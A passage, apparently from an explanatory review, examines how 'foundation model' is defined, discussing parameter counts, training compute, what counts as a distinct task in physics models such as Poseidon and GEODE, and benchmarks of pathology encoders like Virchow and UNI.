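The gap between total and active parameters can be much wider than Mixtral's. For each token, Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts and 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters, or less than 4%. Before Moonshot released the weights, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* estimated 50 billion active parameters, less than half the real number. With closed models, outsiders often don't know even the total. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) tries to estimate it from how well a model has memorized well-known texts. So although a developer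 knows the count in advance, someone else applying the definition may not.

Whether a cutoff counts total or active parameters can decide whether a model qualifies. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes a dense model with 998.3 million parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 8.5 billion, both of which use about a billion per token. A cutoff of one billion total parameters would admit only the second. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) calls total counts misleading as a measure of scale and groups models by active parameters. It acknowledges that active parameters are an imperfect guide to the cost of running a model, which also depends on the model's design and the length of the text.

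Researchers disagree about whether even the active count should include a language model's embedding table, which holds a row of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports 3.31 billion active parameters without the input table and 3.75 billion with it. The choice has affected research findings. Influential studies by OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 gave different advice on how to divide a training budget between model size and data. OpenAI left out embedding parameters, which DeepMind included. According to *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), this difference and OpenAI's use of smaller models account for much of the disagreement.

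Developers can also lower the parameter count without reducing the computation. *Tying the Loop* (2026) studies models that reuse the same experts in several layers. Each token still goes through the same number of steps, but the model stores fewer parameters.

### Small models trained by large ones

Distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one. In ordinary pretraining on "I like ___ sprouts", the network learns only that the hidden word was "Brussels". A large model might give "Brussels" a probability of 0.8 and "bean" 0.15, with the rest spread over other words. In distillation, the small model tries to match all of these probabilities. If the large model gives word i a probability of pᵢ and the small one gives it qᵢ, the loss is

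−(p₁ log q₁ + p₂ log q₂ + …)

which is lowest when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The small model therefore learns which wrong answers were nearly right, as well as which answer was correct.

Meta used this method for Llama-3.2-1B. *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that used the model to predict defects in 3D printing, explains that Meta included the outputs of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters in the model's pretraining. Meta wanted to keep most of the larger models' performance in a model that takes much less compute to fine-tune.

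Developers need a large model to distill a small one, and a defender of parameter count could cite this in reply. But a definition has to classify the small model itself. If people can adapt it to many tasks, it functions as a foundation model whatever its size.

Rogers and Luccioni cite distillation as one reason to define "large" in "large language model" by training data rather than parameter count. They propose a minimum of one billion tokens for English but acknowledge that any threshold is arbitrary. Their definition includes TinyBERT, a distilled version of BERT that they list as having 4.4 million parameters, because its training data had 3.3 billion tokens. It also includes n-gram models built from enough text, although these are essentially tables of how often short sequences of words occur, and few people would now call them large language models.

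### Training data and the 6ND calculation

Parameter count also leaves out how much training a model has had. A common approximation combines the two:

C = 6ND

C is the training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, another 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token, so C ≈ 6ND for the whole training run.

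For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives

C = 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives

C = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

GPT-3 has 22 times as many parameters as Llama 3 8B, but Llama 3 8B took more than twice as much computation to train because it was trained on 50 times as many tokens.

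The same trade-off appears in two DeepMind models that used almost equal training compute. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and Chinchilla had 70 billion, but Chinchilla trained on about four times as many tokens. Chinchilla did better on most language tests, so ranking the two by parameter count would put the weaker model first.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N cannot be the total parameter count, because most of the parameters are not used for a given token. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) instead counts the operations that the active parts of the network perform. Using the active parameter count as N in 6ND approximates that number. The table uses this approximation for DeepSeek's two V4 models and for Arcee's Trinity Large (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026). The figure for Llama 3 405B is Meta's own, from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

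| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | all | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | all | 325 billion | 5.5 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | all | 1.34 trillion | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | all | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
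| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | all | about 15 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro has four times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B but took about a quarter of the compute to train. The estimates for the DeepSeek models are probably somewhat low, since 6ND leaves out the extra compute needed to relate tokens to one another across long texts. 6ND also covers only pretraining. Some laws use compute cutoffs instead of parameter counts, though compute has problems too.

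Compute doesn't measure the quality of the data either. Meta attributes Llama 3's gains over earlier Llama models mainly to better, more diverse data and more training, since the network design had barely changed.

### A one-billion cutoff applied to BERT and CLIP

*Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* notes that a 2023 US bill used a cutoff of one billion parameters. Of the three examples in the original Stanford definition, only GPT-3 meets that cutoff. The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) lists 151 million for a small version of CLIP and 428 million for ViT-L/14, the design OpenAI used for its best-performing CLIP model.

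The same paper also reports results for larger models of the same kind, and two of them fall on either side of the cutoff. ViT-H/14 has 986 million parameters and ViT-g/14 has 1.37 billion. The cutoff would exclude ViT-H/14, even though it did slightly better in a test of finding the right photograph for a caption. It had a correct match among its top five results 94.1% of the time, against 93.5% for ViT-g/14. ViT-H/14 was trained on 34 billion examples, counting repeats, and ViT-g/14 on 13 billion.

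Lowering the cutoff does not help much, because no minimum parameter count can include every version of BERT and exclude VGG16, an image classifier from 2014 that predates the foundation model era. The smaller version of BERT has 110 million parameters, and VGG16 has about 138 million.

A one-billion cutoff would also exclude many specialist models, including OmniJet-α and the 2025 versions of TabPFN. OmniJet-α generates and classifies the sprays of particles that come out of collisions. *Foundation models for high-energy physics* describes it as essentially a smaller version of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, which had only 117 million parameters.

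### The models scientists use

The cutoff would exclude most of the foundation models that scientists were using in 2024, according to Trišović and colleagues at MIT FutureTech. They used a definition with no minimum size to choose 1,629 models from a database kept by the research group Epoch AI, then found 522,248 papers that cited those models.

A paper can cite a model without using it, so the researchers had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, classify each citation from three sentences of context. The categories were background mentions, uses of a model as it was, and customizations such as fine-tuning, and the last two counted as adoption. The classifier mistook about 4.6% of background mentions for adoption. If the errors were independent, a paper with ten background mentions would have a 38% chance of at least one such mistake. The researchers therefore checked samples by hand and reduced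 their totals to allow for false positives. They also weighted the results to represent papers whose full text they could not get.

In 2024, about two-fifths of the models adopted in science had fewer than 100 million parameters, and nearly three-quarters had fewer than one billion. But nearly three-quarters of the new foundation models developed that year had one billion or more. In papers from 2019 to 2024, the most-used model in each of the 12 fields with enough data was ResNet-152, BERT-Large or AlphaFold 2, all of which have fewer than one billion parameters.

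These figures depend partly on the researchers' decision to include older image classifiers such as ResNet-152, which has about 60 million parameters. Vision models made up nearly half of all use in 2024, so leaving out the older classifiers could noticeably increase the typical size. But BERT and AlphaFold 2 would remain, and a one-billion-parameter cutoff would exclude them too.

The study also shows how quickly a model stops counting as large. In 2015, the average model that scientists adopted was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, largely because they used AlexNet, VGG and ResNet. By 2024, scientists had moved to larger models, but developers had done so much faster, and the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average adopted one.

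Trišović and colleagues suspect that scientists would benefit from using larger models, and suggest cost and technical difficulty as likely reasons they don't. Since 2020, papers that used a model with ten times as many parameters appeared, on average, in journals with an impact factor 0.9 higher and received 1.2 times as many citations, after adjusting for field and year. The researchers call this evidence suggestive. Well-funded laboratories may be more likely both to use large models and to publish in prominent journals, and a small model may be all that a scientist needs to sort cells or outline tumours.

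## Range of downstream tasks: what counts as a different task

Sorting cells and outlining tumours are clearly different tasks. It is harder to decide whether sorting lung cells and sorting liver cells are different tasks, and the range-of-tasks criterion depends on such decisions.

Many authors still treat range as the essential criterion because it comes closest to what the name was meant to describe. People could build little on a model that did only one job, even if it had a trillion parameters. But a wide range is easy to claim. Roy, Tripura and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model for energy and radiation systems*, point out that any model trained on several datasets at once can appear to fit the Stanford description, so the term is uninformative unless someone can test the claim.

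Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin (2023) found the same problem in European law. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* compares six sources' definitions of a "general purpose AI system". All the definitions relied on a variety of tasks, functions or purposes, but left open what makes one distinct from another. In a 2022 survey the paper cites, 45% of EU start-ups said their products fell under the draft legal definition, and 13% were not sure.

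### Twenty tasks or one

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on chest X-rays and adapts it to detect pneumonia, a collapsed lung, an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and broken ribs. The developer then tests each version on images from four hospitals. The number of tasks depends on the unit:

| Unit | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Each condition at each hospital | 20 |
| Condition (the label) | 5 |
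| Hospital (the dataset) | 4 |
| Type of output (yes-or-no classification) | 1 |
| Field (chest radiology) | 1 |

These numbers are all correct, but they support different conclusions. Results from four hospitals are decent evidence of how the model would perform at a fifth, but no evidence that it could outline a tumour or draft a report.

The formula for correlated tiles, from the discussion of training data, can be used to estimate roughly how much evidence twenty such results provide about an untried task. If pretraining's benefits on any two of the tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the twenty results provide as much evidence as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because finding the real correlation would require testing many more kinds of task.

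Even with an official list of tasks, someone would have to decide how broad each task should be. Uuk and colleagues consider several possible lists. O\*NET, a database of occupations, has 19,500 task statements and a shorter list of 300 broader work activities. BIG-bench, a benchmark for language models, has 213 tasks. The longer O\*NET list counts recommending economic policies and advising on economic policies as two tasks. Uuk and colleagues also discuss a proposal to set the threshold at ten or more tasks from an official EU list. A tool that only drafts policy memos might reach ten on the long O\*NET list and fall well short on the short one. Developers would also have a reason to game the count. Uuk and colleagues worry that companies would fail tests on purpose to escape regulation, while a developer who wants the label can split one task into several.

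Poseidon, a physics model from ETH Zurich, is a real case like the X-ray example. It solves partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities such as pressure or temperature vary over space and time. In *POSEIDON*, Herde, Raonić and colleagues (2024) pretrained it on two sets of equations for fluids and then fine-tuned it for 15 downstream tasks. They count each solution operator as a task, meaning each rule that turns the given conditions, such as the initial state of a fluid, into the solution. Counting equations instead gives a much smaller number, since six of the 15 tasks use the same two sets of equations as the pretraining, with different starting conditions. Counting types of output gives only one task, because the output is always the solution of a PDE.

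That last count understates Poseidon's range. Nine of the tasks involve equations that were absent from its pretraining, including equations for waves and steady states. The number 15 is fair as long as readers know what is being counted as a task.

### Designed for many tasks, adaptable to many, or shown on many

Someone who calls a model general may mean that its developers designed it for many tasks, that people could adapt it to many, or that people have shown it doing many.

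Design is the easiest of these to establish, since developers can announce it, and a 2022 draft of the EU's AI Act relied on the provider's intention. But intentions are a poor guide to what a model can do. Uuk and colleagues describe how players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, used prompts to get at abilities of GPT-3 that the game was not meant to offer.

The Stanford definition is about adaptability. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review chapter that covers particle physics, similarly describes a foundation model as one that "may potentially be generalized for any task defined in the data domain". Such a claim is hard to refute, because a failure may only mean that nobody has found the right way to adapt the model. The standard is also too easy to meet if quality does not matter. Uuk and colleagues give the example of a crude autocomplete program, which could in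 principle finish a complex report but would do it badly.

Demonstrations are better evidence, but they depend on which tasks people have tested. If only demonstrated tasks counted, an unchanged model could become a foundation model when a paper about it was published. Tests also miss abilities that appear only with the right input. "Foundation model" is probably best read as meaning an adaptable model, with demonstrated tasks as evidence of adaptability. It would then still be unclear whether a new model tested on only one task is a foundation model.

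### How much adaptation to allow

A model's range also depends on how much users are allowed to change it. If they can retrain every parameter for as long as they like, almost any network can learn almost any task, and the pretraining may have contributed nothing. If they can only write prompts, GPT-3 still has a wide range, but Poseidon has hardly any, because a user can give it a new initial state but has no way to describe a new equation to it.

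*On the Power of Foundation Models* (Yuan, 2022) gives a mathematical version of this point. Yuan imagines a model with unlimited data, size and computing power that has learned its pretraining task perfectly, and asks what else it could do. He treats the data as a category, a mathematical structure of objects and the relationships between them. The pretraining task determines which relationships the model learns. Yuan proves that prompting can solve a new task if and only if the task is "representable" in that category. Roughly, this means that some object's relationships to all the inputs already contain the answers, and that object serves as the prompt.

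For example, developers can pretrain a network to predict how far a picture has been rotated. Even if the network learns this perfectly, there may be no prompt that makes it classify pictures or outline the objects in them. In theory, adding a small network and training it on labelled examples removes this limit, given enough data and a pretraining task that extracts enough information. Yuan calls this fine-tuning, although the pretrained parameters stay frozen, so it is closer to an elaborate probe. The theorem gives little guidance on how many examples a real model needs, but it shows that "can be adapted" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the method of adaptation.

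Poseidon's adaptation falls between prompting and retraining. For a new equation, Herde and colleagues reset the layers that carry data into and out of the model to random values, keep the pretrained values everywhere else, and then train the whole model. On the median task, Poseidon needed about 20 examples to match a Fourier Neural Operator, a standard network for learning PDE solutions, trained from scratch on 1,024. One task was the Poisson equation, whose solutions are smooth and steady, unlike the moving fluids in the pretraining data. After one example, Poseidon more or less returned its input, but after 16 it had learned the basics of smoothing. It still did well when the researchers froze the inner parameters and trained only the outer layers, which is good evidence that the pretraining supplied something useful.

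Another question is whether a single copy of a model has to do all its tasks. Herde and colleagues fine-tune Poseidon separately for each task, so each of the 15 tasks has its own adapted copy. Roy and colleagues measured how training a single copy on new problems affects its performance on old ones. Their model, GEODE, predicts fluid flow, radiation doses and stresses in materials. When they fine-tuned the whole model on new problems, its errors on the old ones grew by factors of 14 to 29. They also tried freezing the shared core and training a new interface with 2.1% as many parameters as the model. GEODE then learned to predict flow in a heat exchanger with a median error of 0.7%, and its earlier predictions did not change.

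### The generous proposal: particle physics

*Foundation models for high-energy physics* gives what it calls a generous interpretation of the Stanford definition. The model must be pretrained with the aim of serving other tasks, be fine-tuned on a different task or dataset, and do better on the downstream task than it would without the pretrained representation. The third condition rules out cases in which the downstream performance comes entirely from retraining.

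The review drops four common requirements: self-supervision, a minimum number or diversity of tasks, the ability to handle a new task from a few examples or none, and the ability to take more than one kind of data. Particle physicists can do without self-supervision because they have accurate simulations that come with labels.

For seven of the ten models that the review compares, the only downstream task it lists is some form of classification. The Particle Transformer, for instance, learns to classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions, and its developers then fine-tune it to classify jets in other datasets. If tasks had to differ in their type of output, only three models would remain. They include OmniJet-α, which generates jets as well as classifying them, and OmniLearn, which can also look for anomalies and correct measurements for detector distortions.

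There is a good practical case for this leniency. Physicists who study rare processes often have little simulated data, so a representation that improves classification on a small dataset is useful to them even if classification is all it does. The conditions are also fairly easy to check because they require only one comparison on one task.

But the rule covers a lot of ordinary transfer learning. The ImageNet network behind R-CNN, Malik's example from 2014, would meet the conditions about reuse and improvement. Only the requirement for an explicit intention might exclude it, and the review applies that requirement loosely. The review includes L-GATr because its developers pretrained and fine-tuned it, although they do not claim to have built a foundation model.

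Under the review's conditions, a downstream task must reuse what the model has learned, not just its design. Researchers also used OmniJet-α's design to generate showers of particles in a calorimeter, a detector that measures energy. They did not carry over the parameters from the jet model, because they assumed that jets and showers had too little in common. The experiment shows that the design is reusable, but generating showers does not count as a downstream task of the jet model.

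### The strict proposal: computational science

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, think researchers who simulate physical systems have been using the label too freely. In their view this makes the term less useful and confuses comparisons between models. They propose that a foundation model in their field must learn from data covering a broad range of applications or physical systems, serve as a reusable base, and generalize widely in four respects:

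- scientific problems, such as fluid mechanics and solid mechanics
- computational domains, meaning different shapes and different meshes, the grids that divide them up
- tasks, such as simulating a system, inferring its unknown properties from measurements, or controlling it
- physical conditions, such as materials, initial states and what happens at the boundaries

It must do all this "without requiring retraining from scratch or structural modification", though a little fine-tuning is acceptable. Choi and colleagues would also like such models to obey physical laws, extrapolate in space and time, improve with more data and come with mathematical guarantees, but their definition does not require any of this.

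Their standard of comparison is the finite element method, which engineers have long used to simulate bridges, engines and much else. The method divides an object into small pieces, or elements, and approximates the unknown solution u as a sum of simple functions, usually polynomials, each of which is zero outside a few neighbouring elements:

u(x) ≈ c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x)

Once this sum is put into the governing equation, the only unknowns are the numbers c₁ to cₙ. For a linear problem, they are the solution to a system Kc = f, where K comes from the equation and the mesh, and f from the loads or heat sources. An engineer who moves from heat in a pipe to stress in a bridge changes K and f but can keep the same method and much of the same software. A mature theory also bounds the errors. Choi and colleagues want a learned model to be about as widely useful as this method, which they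 do not call a foundation model because it learns nothing from data.

The comparison is demanding and not entirely fair. The finite element method works on a new equation because the user writes the equation down, whereas Poseidon has to infer it from examples. The finite element method also only simulates, so engineers who want to infer a material's properties or control a machine put another algorithm around the simulation. If that is good enough for the finite element method, it is hard to see why a learned simulator should have to do these tasks by itself.

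Choi and colleagues name three kinds of model that fall short:

- DeepONet, a network that learns solution operators, has helped a conventional solver reach the answer faster on the Helmholtz equation, which describes waves of a fixed frequency. It did not solve the problem alone.
- A pretrained Fourier Neural Operator transferred between several PDEs after fine-tuning, but Choi and colleagues consider the adaptation expensive and the range narrow, since all the equations were of one type (linear and elliptic).
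- Poseidon, they write, lacks demonstrations of reuse across tasks, boundary conditions or domain topologies.

Choi and colleagues are partly wrong about Poseidon. They object that it has been tested only on steady, incompressible flow, citing *Geometry Matters* (2025), a benchmark of steady flow around complicated shapes. That describes the benchmark, but Herde and colleagues had already tested Poseidon on much more. All its pretraining data had periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves one side of the square re-enters on the other, and many of the downstream tasks had different ones. The evidence on shapes is thinner, because only one task used a domain other than a plain square. The objection still holds for tasks in Choi's sense, because all 15 downstream tasks are simulations. Herde and colleagues describe the extension to inverse problems and optimization as fairly straightforward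 but leave it to future work.

### Whether any existing model passes the strict test

Choi and colleagues write that a model meeting their definition "may" already exist, but that their criteria make one hard to build. They compare seven published works with their own proposal, the data-driven finite element method, and find that only their own meets every criterion. The method keeps the finite element procedure but replaces the polynomials with functions learned from simulations of small pieces. In one test, functions learned from 2 × 2 blocks of a porous material predicted the flow through a 16 × 16 block with less than 4% error, about 24 times faster than the ordinary method.

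These are good results, but they come from several separately trained systems, while the definition is about a single model. Choi and colleagues themselves describe their proposal as a framework, not a specific method. The closest they come to a single general model is one network trained on two equations, Poisson and Burgers, with average errors of about 6% and 1% on new cases of those equations. That is a narrower demonstration than Poseidon's. The comparison also includes some criteria, such as consistency with physical laws and mathematical rigour, that the paper elsewhere calls desirable but not required.

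The people who build these models share much of the ambition. *Towards a Physics Foundation Model* (2025), which introduced a model called GPhyT, takes "train once, deploy anywhere" as its goal. Roy and colleagues, the builders of GEODE, went further and wrote a test that their own model could fail. It has six requirements:

1. All tasks share a substantial pretrained core.
2. The tasks involve different physics.
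3. They start from different kinds of information, such as sensor readings or a history of loads.
4. The outputs keep their own shapes and coordinates.
5. A new task changes only a small part of the model, leaves earlier tasks intact and benefits from the pretraining.
6. The builders compare the model with specialist models and report any loss of accuracy.

Roy and colleagues give GEODE full marks on five requirements and a partial mark on the sixth, because specialist models were more accurate on three of its five problems. They give Poseidon full marks on only three. They do not offer the test as a universal definition, and it favours GEODE's strengths. They acknowledge that Poseidon and several other models learned from far more data and a wider range of equations. The requirement that pretraining help with the new task is the most useful part of the test, since GEODE met it only under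 some conditions. Its pretrained core helped most when data for a new problem were scarce, and with enough data it did no better than a core filled with random numbers.

GEODE would probably fail Choi's test anyway. It needs new input and output layers for each problem, which looks like a structural change, and its builders did not evaluate it on shapes outside its training data.

Independent tests of the other candidates offer little encouragement to those hoping for a universal model. In *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested five designs, including Poseidon and GPhyT, on eight kinds of physics. They call the models "conditional rather than universal generalists". In 15 of the 40 combinations of design and physics, the pretrained model did worse than one of the same size trained from scratch. When the time between frames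 was outside the training range, errors in the hardest cases rose to seven or eight times their usual level.

In *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading*, Rautela, Most and colleagues (2026) adapted small versions of Poseidon and another model, MORPH, to problems involving explosions and cracking metal. Both models had been pretrained mostly on fluid problems. Pretraining cut the error by at most about half, and the benefit shrank as training data increased. MORPH, which Rautela also led the work on, did better on cracking without pretraining. Rautela and colleagues argue that these models should be tested on varied problems like these before anyone considers them general-purpose.

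MORPH's result is also a problem for the generous definition. MORPH fails the particle-physics review's third condition on the cracking task, although pretraining had helped it on other problems. Whether a model meets the condition therefore depends on the task, and sometimes on the amount of data. The review's wording suggests that one success is enough.

No candidate is known to cover Choi's full range of tasks. *Harnessing AI for Inverse Partial Differential Equation Problems* (2026) finds that PDE foundation models mostly predict how a system will behave, and that models designed to infer causes from observations are still largely absent. It cites FluidZero as an early exception, which handles prediction, parameter identification, design and control, but only for fluids interacting with solid structures.

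Choi and colleagues would probably not count a language model that writes and runs finite element programs as a foundation model, even though it could cover many fields and tasks with no change to its network. The program would do the numerical work, and they want a model that learns directly from scientific data such as simulations and measurements.

The answer could change if a model needed to be general only within one field. Choi and colleagues list this as an open question, although their definition seems to rule it out. Yet their examples of foundation models in computer vision include SAM, which works only on images and mainly outlines the objects in them. If SAM is broad enough for vision, a model of fluids or atoms could arguably be broad enough for science. MACE-MP-0 learned from more than 150,000 crystal structures, and chemists have applied it to solids, liquids, gases and catalysts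 without retraining it. Choi and colleagues praise its generalization within atomic simulation but fault it for not generalizing further.

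## Pathology: models called foundation models and what benchmarks show about size

Pathologists diagnose cancer and many other diseases by examining thin, stained slices of tissue. Researchers routinely use the term "foundation model" for models that only analyze images of these slices, though such models are general within one field at best. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to models ranging from 22 million to 15 billion parameters. Several groups have compared these models on the same tasks, so pathology has better evidence than most fields on whether more parameters or more data make a model more useful.

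### From slide to diagnosis

A whole-slide image can be more than 100,000 pixels wide, too large for a network to process at once, so software discards the empty glass and cuts the tissue into small tiles. Virchow's tiles are 224 pixels across, or about a tenth of a millimetre of tissue, and the average slide in its training archive yields almost 9,000 of them. A large pretrained network, the encoder, then turns each tile into a list of numbers called an embedding. Virchow's embeddings have 2,560 numbers, and those of UNI, another widely used model, have 1,024.

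"Foundation model" usually refers to the encoder, which can be pretrained without diagnoses. UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath all use a method called DINOv2, which trains a student network alongside a teacher network. The student is given cropped, recoloured or partly hidden versions of a tile and is trained to produce embeddings close to the teacher's. The teacher is a running average of earlier versions of the student.

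A second, much smaller network, the aggregator, combines the tile embeddings into a description of the whole slide. A plain average would drown out a small tumour, so many aggregators give each tile a score and use the scores as weights. If tile k has embedding hₖ and score sₖ, its weight is

aₖ = exp(sₖ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

and the slide's embedding is

z = a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + … + aₙhₙ

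A linear classifier then turns z into a diagnosis. Suppose 10 of a slide's 10,000 tiles contain tumour. In a plain average, those tiles make up 0.1% of the result. If their scores are 7 points higher than those of the other tiles, they make up about 52% of the weighted average.

Training the aggregator takes only one label per slide or specimen, such as "cancer" from the pathologist's report, so nobody has to outline the tumour. For a new task, developers can keep the same encoder and train another aggregator, which is the kind of easy reuse that the name "foundation model" implies.

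### UNI, Virchow and Prov-GigaPath

UNI was trained on slides from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and Prov-GigaPath on slides from Providence, a health system in the western United States. Virchow was trained on slides from Memorial Sloan Kettering.

| Model | Slides | Encoder parameters | Tasks in the developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 100,426 | 307 million | 33 or 34 |
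| Virchow | 1,488,550 | 632 million | detection of 16 types of cancer, 9 biomarkers, 8 tests on single tiles |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171,189 | 1.1 billion | 26 |

Even these task counts are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues give 34 tasks for UNI, while *A Clinical Benchmark of Public Self-Supervised Pathology Foundation Models* (Campanella, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives 33. Virchow's total is 18 if cancer detection counts as one task and 33 if each type of cancer counts separately.

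Virchow was trained on by far the most slides but has little more than half as many parameters as Prov-GigaPath. UNI is the smallest of the three by both measures.

Vorontsov and colleagues, who built Virchow, justify the term "foundation model" largely by scale. They write that foundation models learn without hand-written labels from datasets "orders of magnitude greater than any used historically for computational pathology", and that the resulting embeddings "can generalize well to diverse predictive tasks". They also write that performance depends crucially on dataset and model size, so their account contains every part of the three-part definition.

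Virchow's dataset is much larger than earlier ones, but the contrast is weaker for some of its rivals. Vorontsov and colleagues put earlier datasets, which had one label per slide or group of slides, at around 10,000 slides. Virchow's is about 150 times that size and UNI's about 10 times. But Phikon, a 2023 model that they also treat as a foundation model, learned from only 6,093 slides. Its dataset had 43 million tiles, so whether it was enormous depends on whether one counts slides or tiles.

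To test Virchow, they trained an aggregator to detect cancer in any tissue, then repeated this with three other encoders. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen cancer specimen a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The results rose with size:

- CTransPath, 28 million parameters: 0.907
- Phikon, 86 million: 0.932
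- UNI, 307 million: 0.940
- Virchow, 632 million: 0.950

That is a gain of roughly 0.03 for each tenfold increase in parameters. But the four models also differ in training method and data, so comparing them can't show how much of the gain came from size. Virchow was trained on by far the most slides, and half the test specimens came from the hospital that supplied those slides, although Virchow also led on the other half.

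The comparison with specialist software is a better argument for calling Virchow a foundation model, because one encoder came close to two specialised products with a small fraction of their labels. Paige, the company behind Virchow, sells the two products, which detect prostate and breast cancer. The prostate product learned from 66,713 labelled blocks of tissue, while the Virchow-based detector had only 2,829 labelled groups of prostate slides. The product still did better, with an AUC of 0.995 against 0.980, which means that it ranked a healthy specimen above a cancerous one about a quarter as often. For breast cancer the scores were closer, 0.992 for the product and 0.985 for the Virchow-based detector, and the detector did better on some rare variants.

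Specialist models can beat foundation models by wider margins. *Next-generation lung cancer pathology*, a 2024 study, compares a network trained on detailed manual outlines with simple classifiers built on UNI and Prov-GigaPath. On small patches of tissue, the specialist network distinguished lung cancer subtypes with an AUC of 0.946, against 0.923 with UNI and 0.901 with Prov-GigaPath. On one set of biopsies, its lead over the UNI-based model was much larger, 0.985 against 0.883. The study shows that a hospital with enough annotated slides and only one question to answer may not need a foundation model. It doesn't show that UNI's embeddings are poor, because the specialist network had far more detailed labels.

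Zhang and colleagues point out that many studies use as much labelled data as they can get for each task, which makes it hard to measure how much labelling these models save in practice.

### Alfasly's retrieval test

Alfasly, Nejat and colleagues (2023) asked in *When is a Foundation Model a Foundation Model* whether large models with general training should be called foundation models if smaller networks produce better embeddings. The researchers, at the Mayo Clinic, tested this on retrieval, the task of finding the slides from other patients that are most similar to a given patient's slide. A pathologist with a puzzling case could then look up how doctors had diagnosed the closest matches.

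They used Yottixel, a search engine that represents each slide by a small selection of its tiles. To compare slide A with slide B, it finds the closest tile in B for each tile in A, then takes the median of those distances:

d(A, B) = medianᵢ ( minⱼ distance(aᵢ, bⱼ) )

The median keeps a few odd tiles, such as those showing a fold in the tissue, from skewing the result. There is no aggregator to train, so the search depends heavily on the encoder. Tizhoosh (2024) writes in *Foundation Models and Information Retrieval in Digital Pathology* that image search will not be accurate if the features come from a poorly trained model.

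The researchers took out one patient at a time, searched among the rest, and predicted the missing diagnosis from the top match or from a majority vote among the top three or five. They had four groups of patients from their own archive:

- 73 with breast tumours of 16 subtypes
- 324 with fatty liver disease or normal liver tissue, in 3 classes
- 660 with skin cancer of different grades or normal skin, in 4 classes
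- 209 with colorectal polyps, in 3 classes

The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of patients given a diagnosis who really have it) with recall R (the share of patients with the disease whom the search identifies):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Three of the five encoders, CLIP and two models derived from it, had about 100 million parameters each. The other two were smaller networks trained on The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of tumour slides and genetic data.

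| Encoder | Training images | Average F1, Mayo patients | Average F1, public datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million captioned images | 55% | 77.2% |
| BiomedCLIP | CLIP's, plus 15 million biomedical images from online sources | 59% | 78.7% |
| PLIP | CLIP's, plus 208,414 pathology images from Twitter | 60% | 79.1% |
| DinoSSLPath | TCGA slides, without labels | 65% | 82.3% |
| KimiaNet | TCGA slides, with diagnoses | 65% | 79.5% |

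Alfasly and colleagues conclude that models labelled "foundational" may struggle to match conventional models trained on better data. They suggest that a model deserves the label if it generalizes well and represents tissue accurately, a standard that emphasizes performance rather than size.

The averages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each covers only ten results, three each for liver, skin and colorectal patients and one for breast, and the paper reports no significance tests. The breast group, where the best network scored 56% and PLIP 45%, had fewer than five patients per subtype on average. In the skin group, KimiaNet beat PLIP by 15 points on the top match but by only two in a majority vote among the top five matches. For colorectal polyps, PLIP was within two points of both smaller networks on every measure. On the public datasets, KimiaNet led PLIP by only 0.4 points.

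The encoders also differ in design, training method and data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size. None of the three larger models was trained on a hospital's slide archive, so their results are weak evidence about UNI or Virchow. Retrieval without adaptation is only one use of an encoder, and an aggregator trained on labelled slides might have narrowed the gap.

The team had ties to some of the systems it tested. Tizhoosh, the senior author, helped develop Yottixel, which he describes as a commercial product, and another member had worked on KimiaNet. These ties cannot explain why DinoSSLPath, which a different group developed, did just as well.

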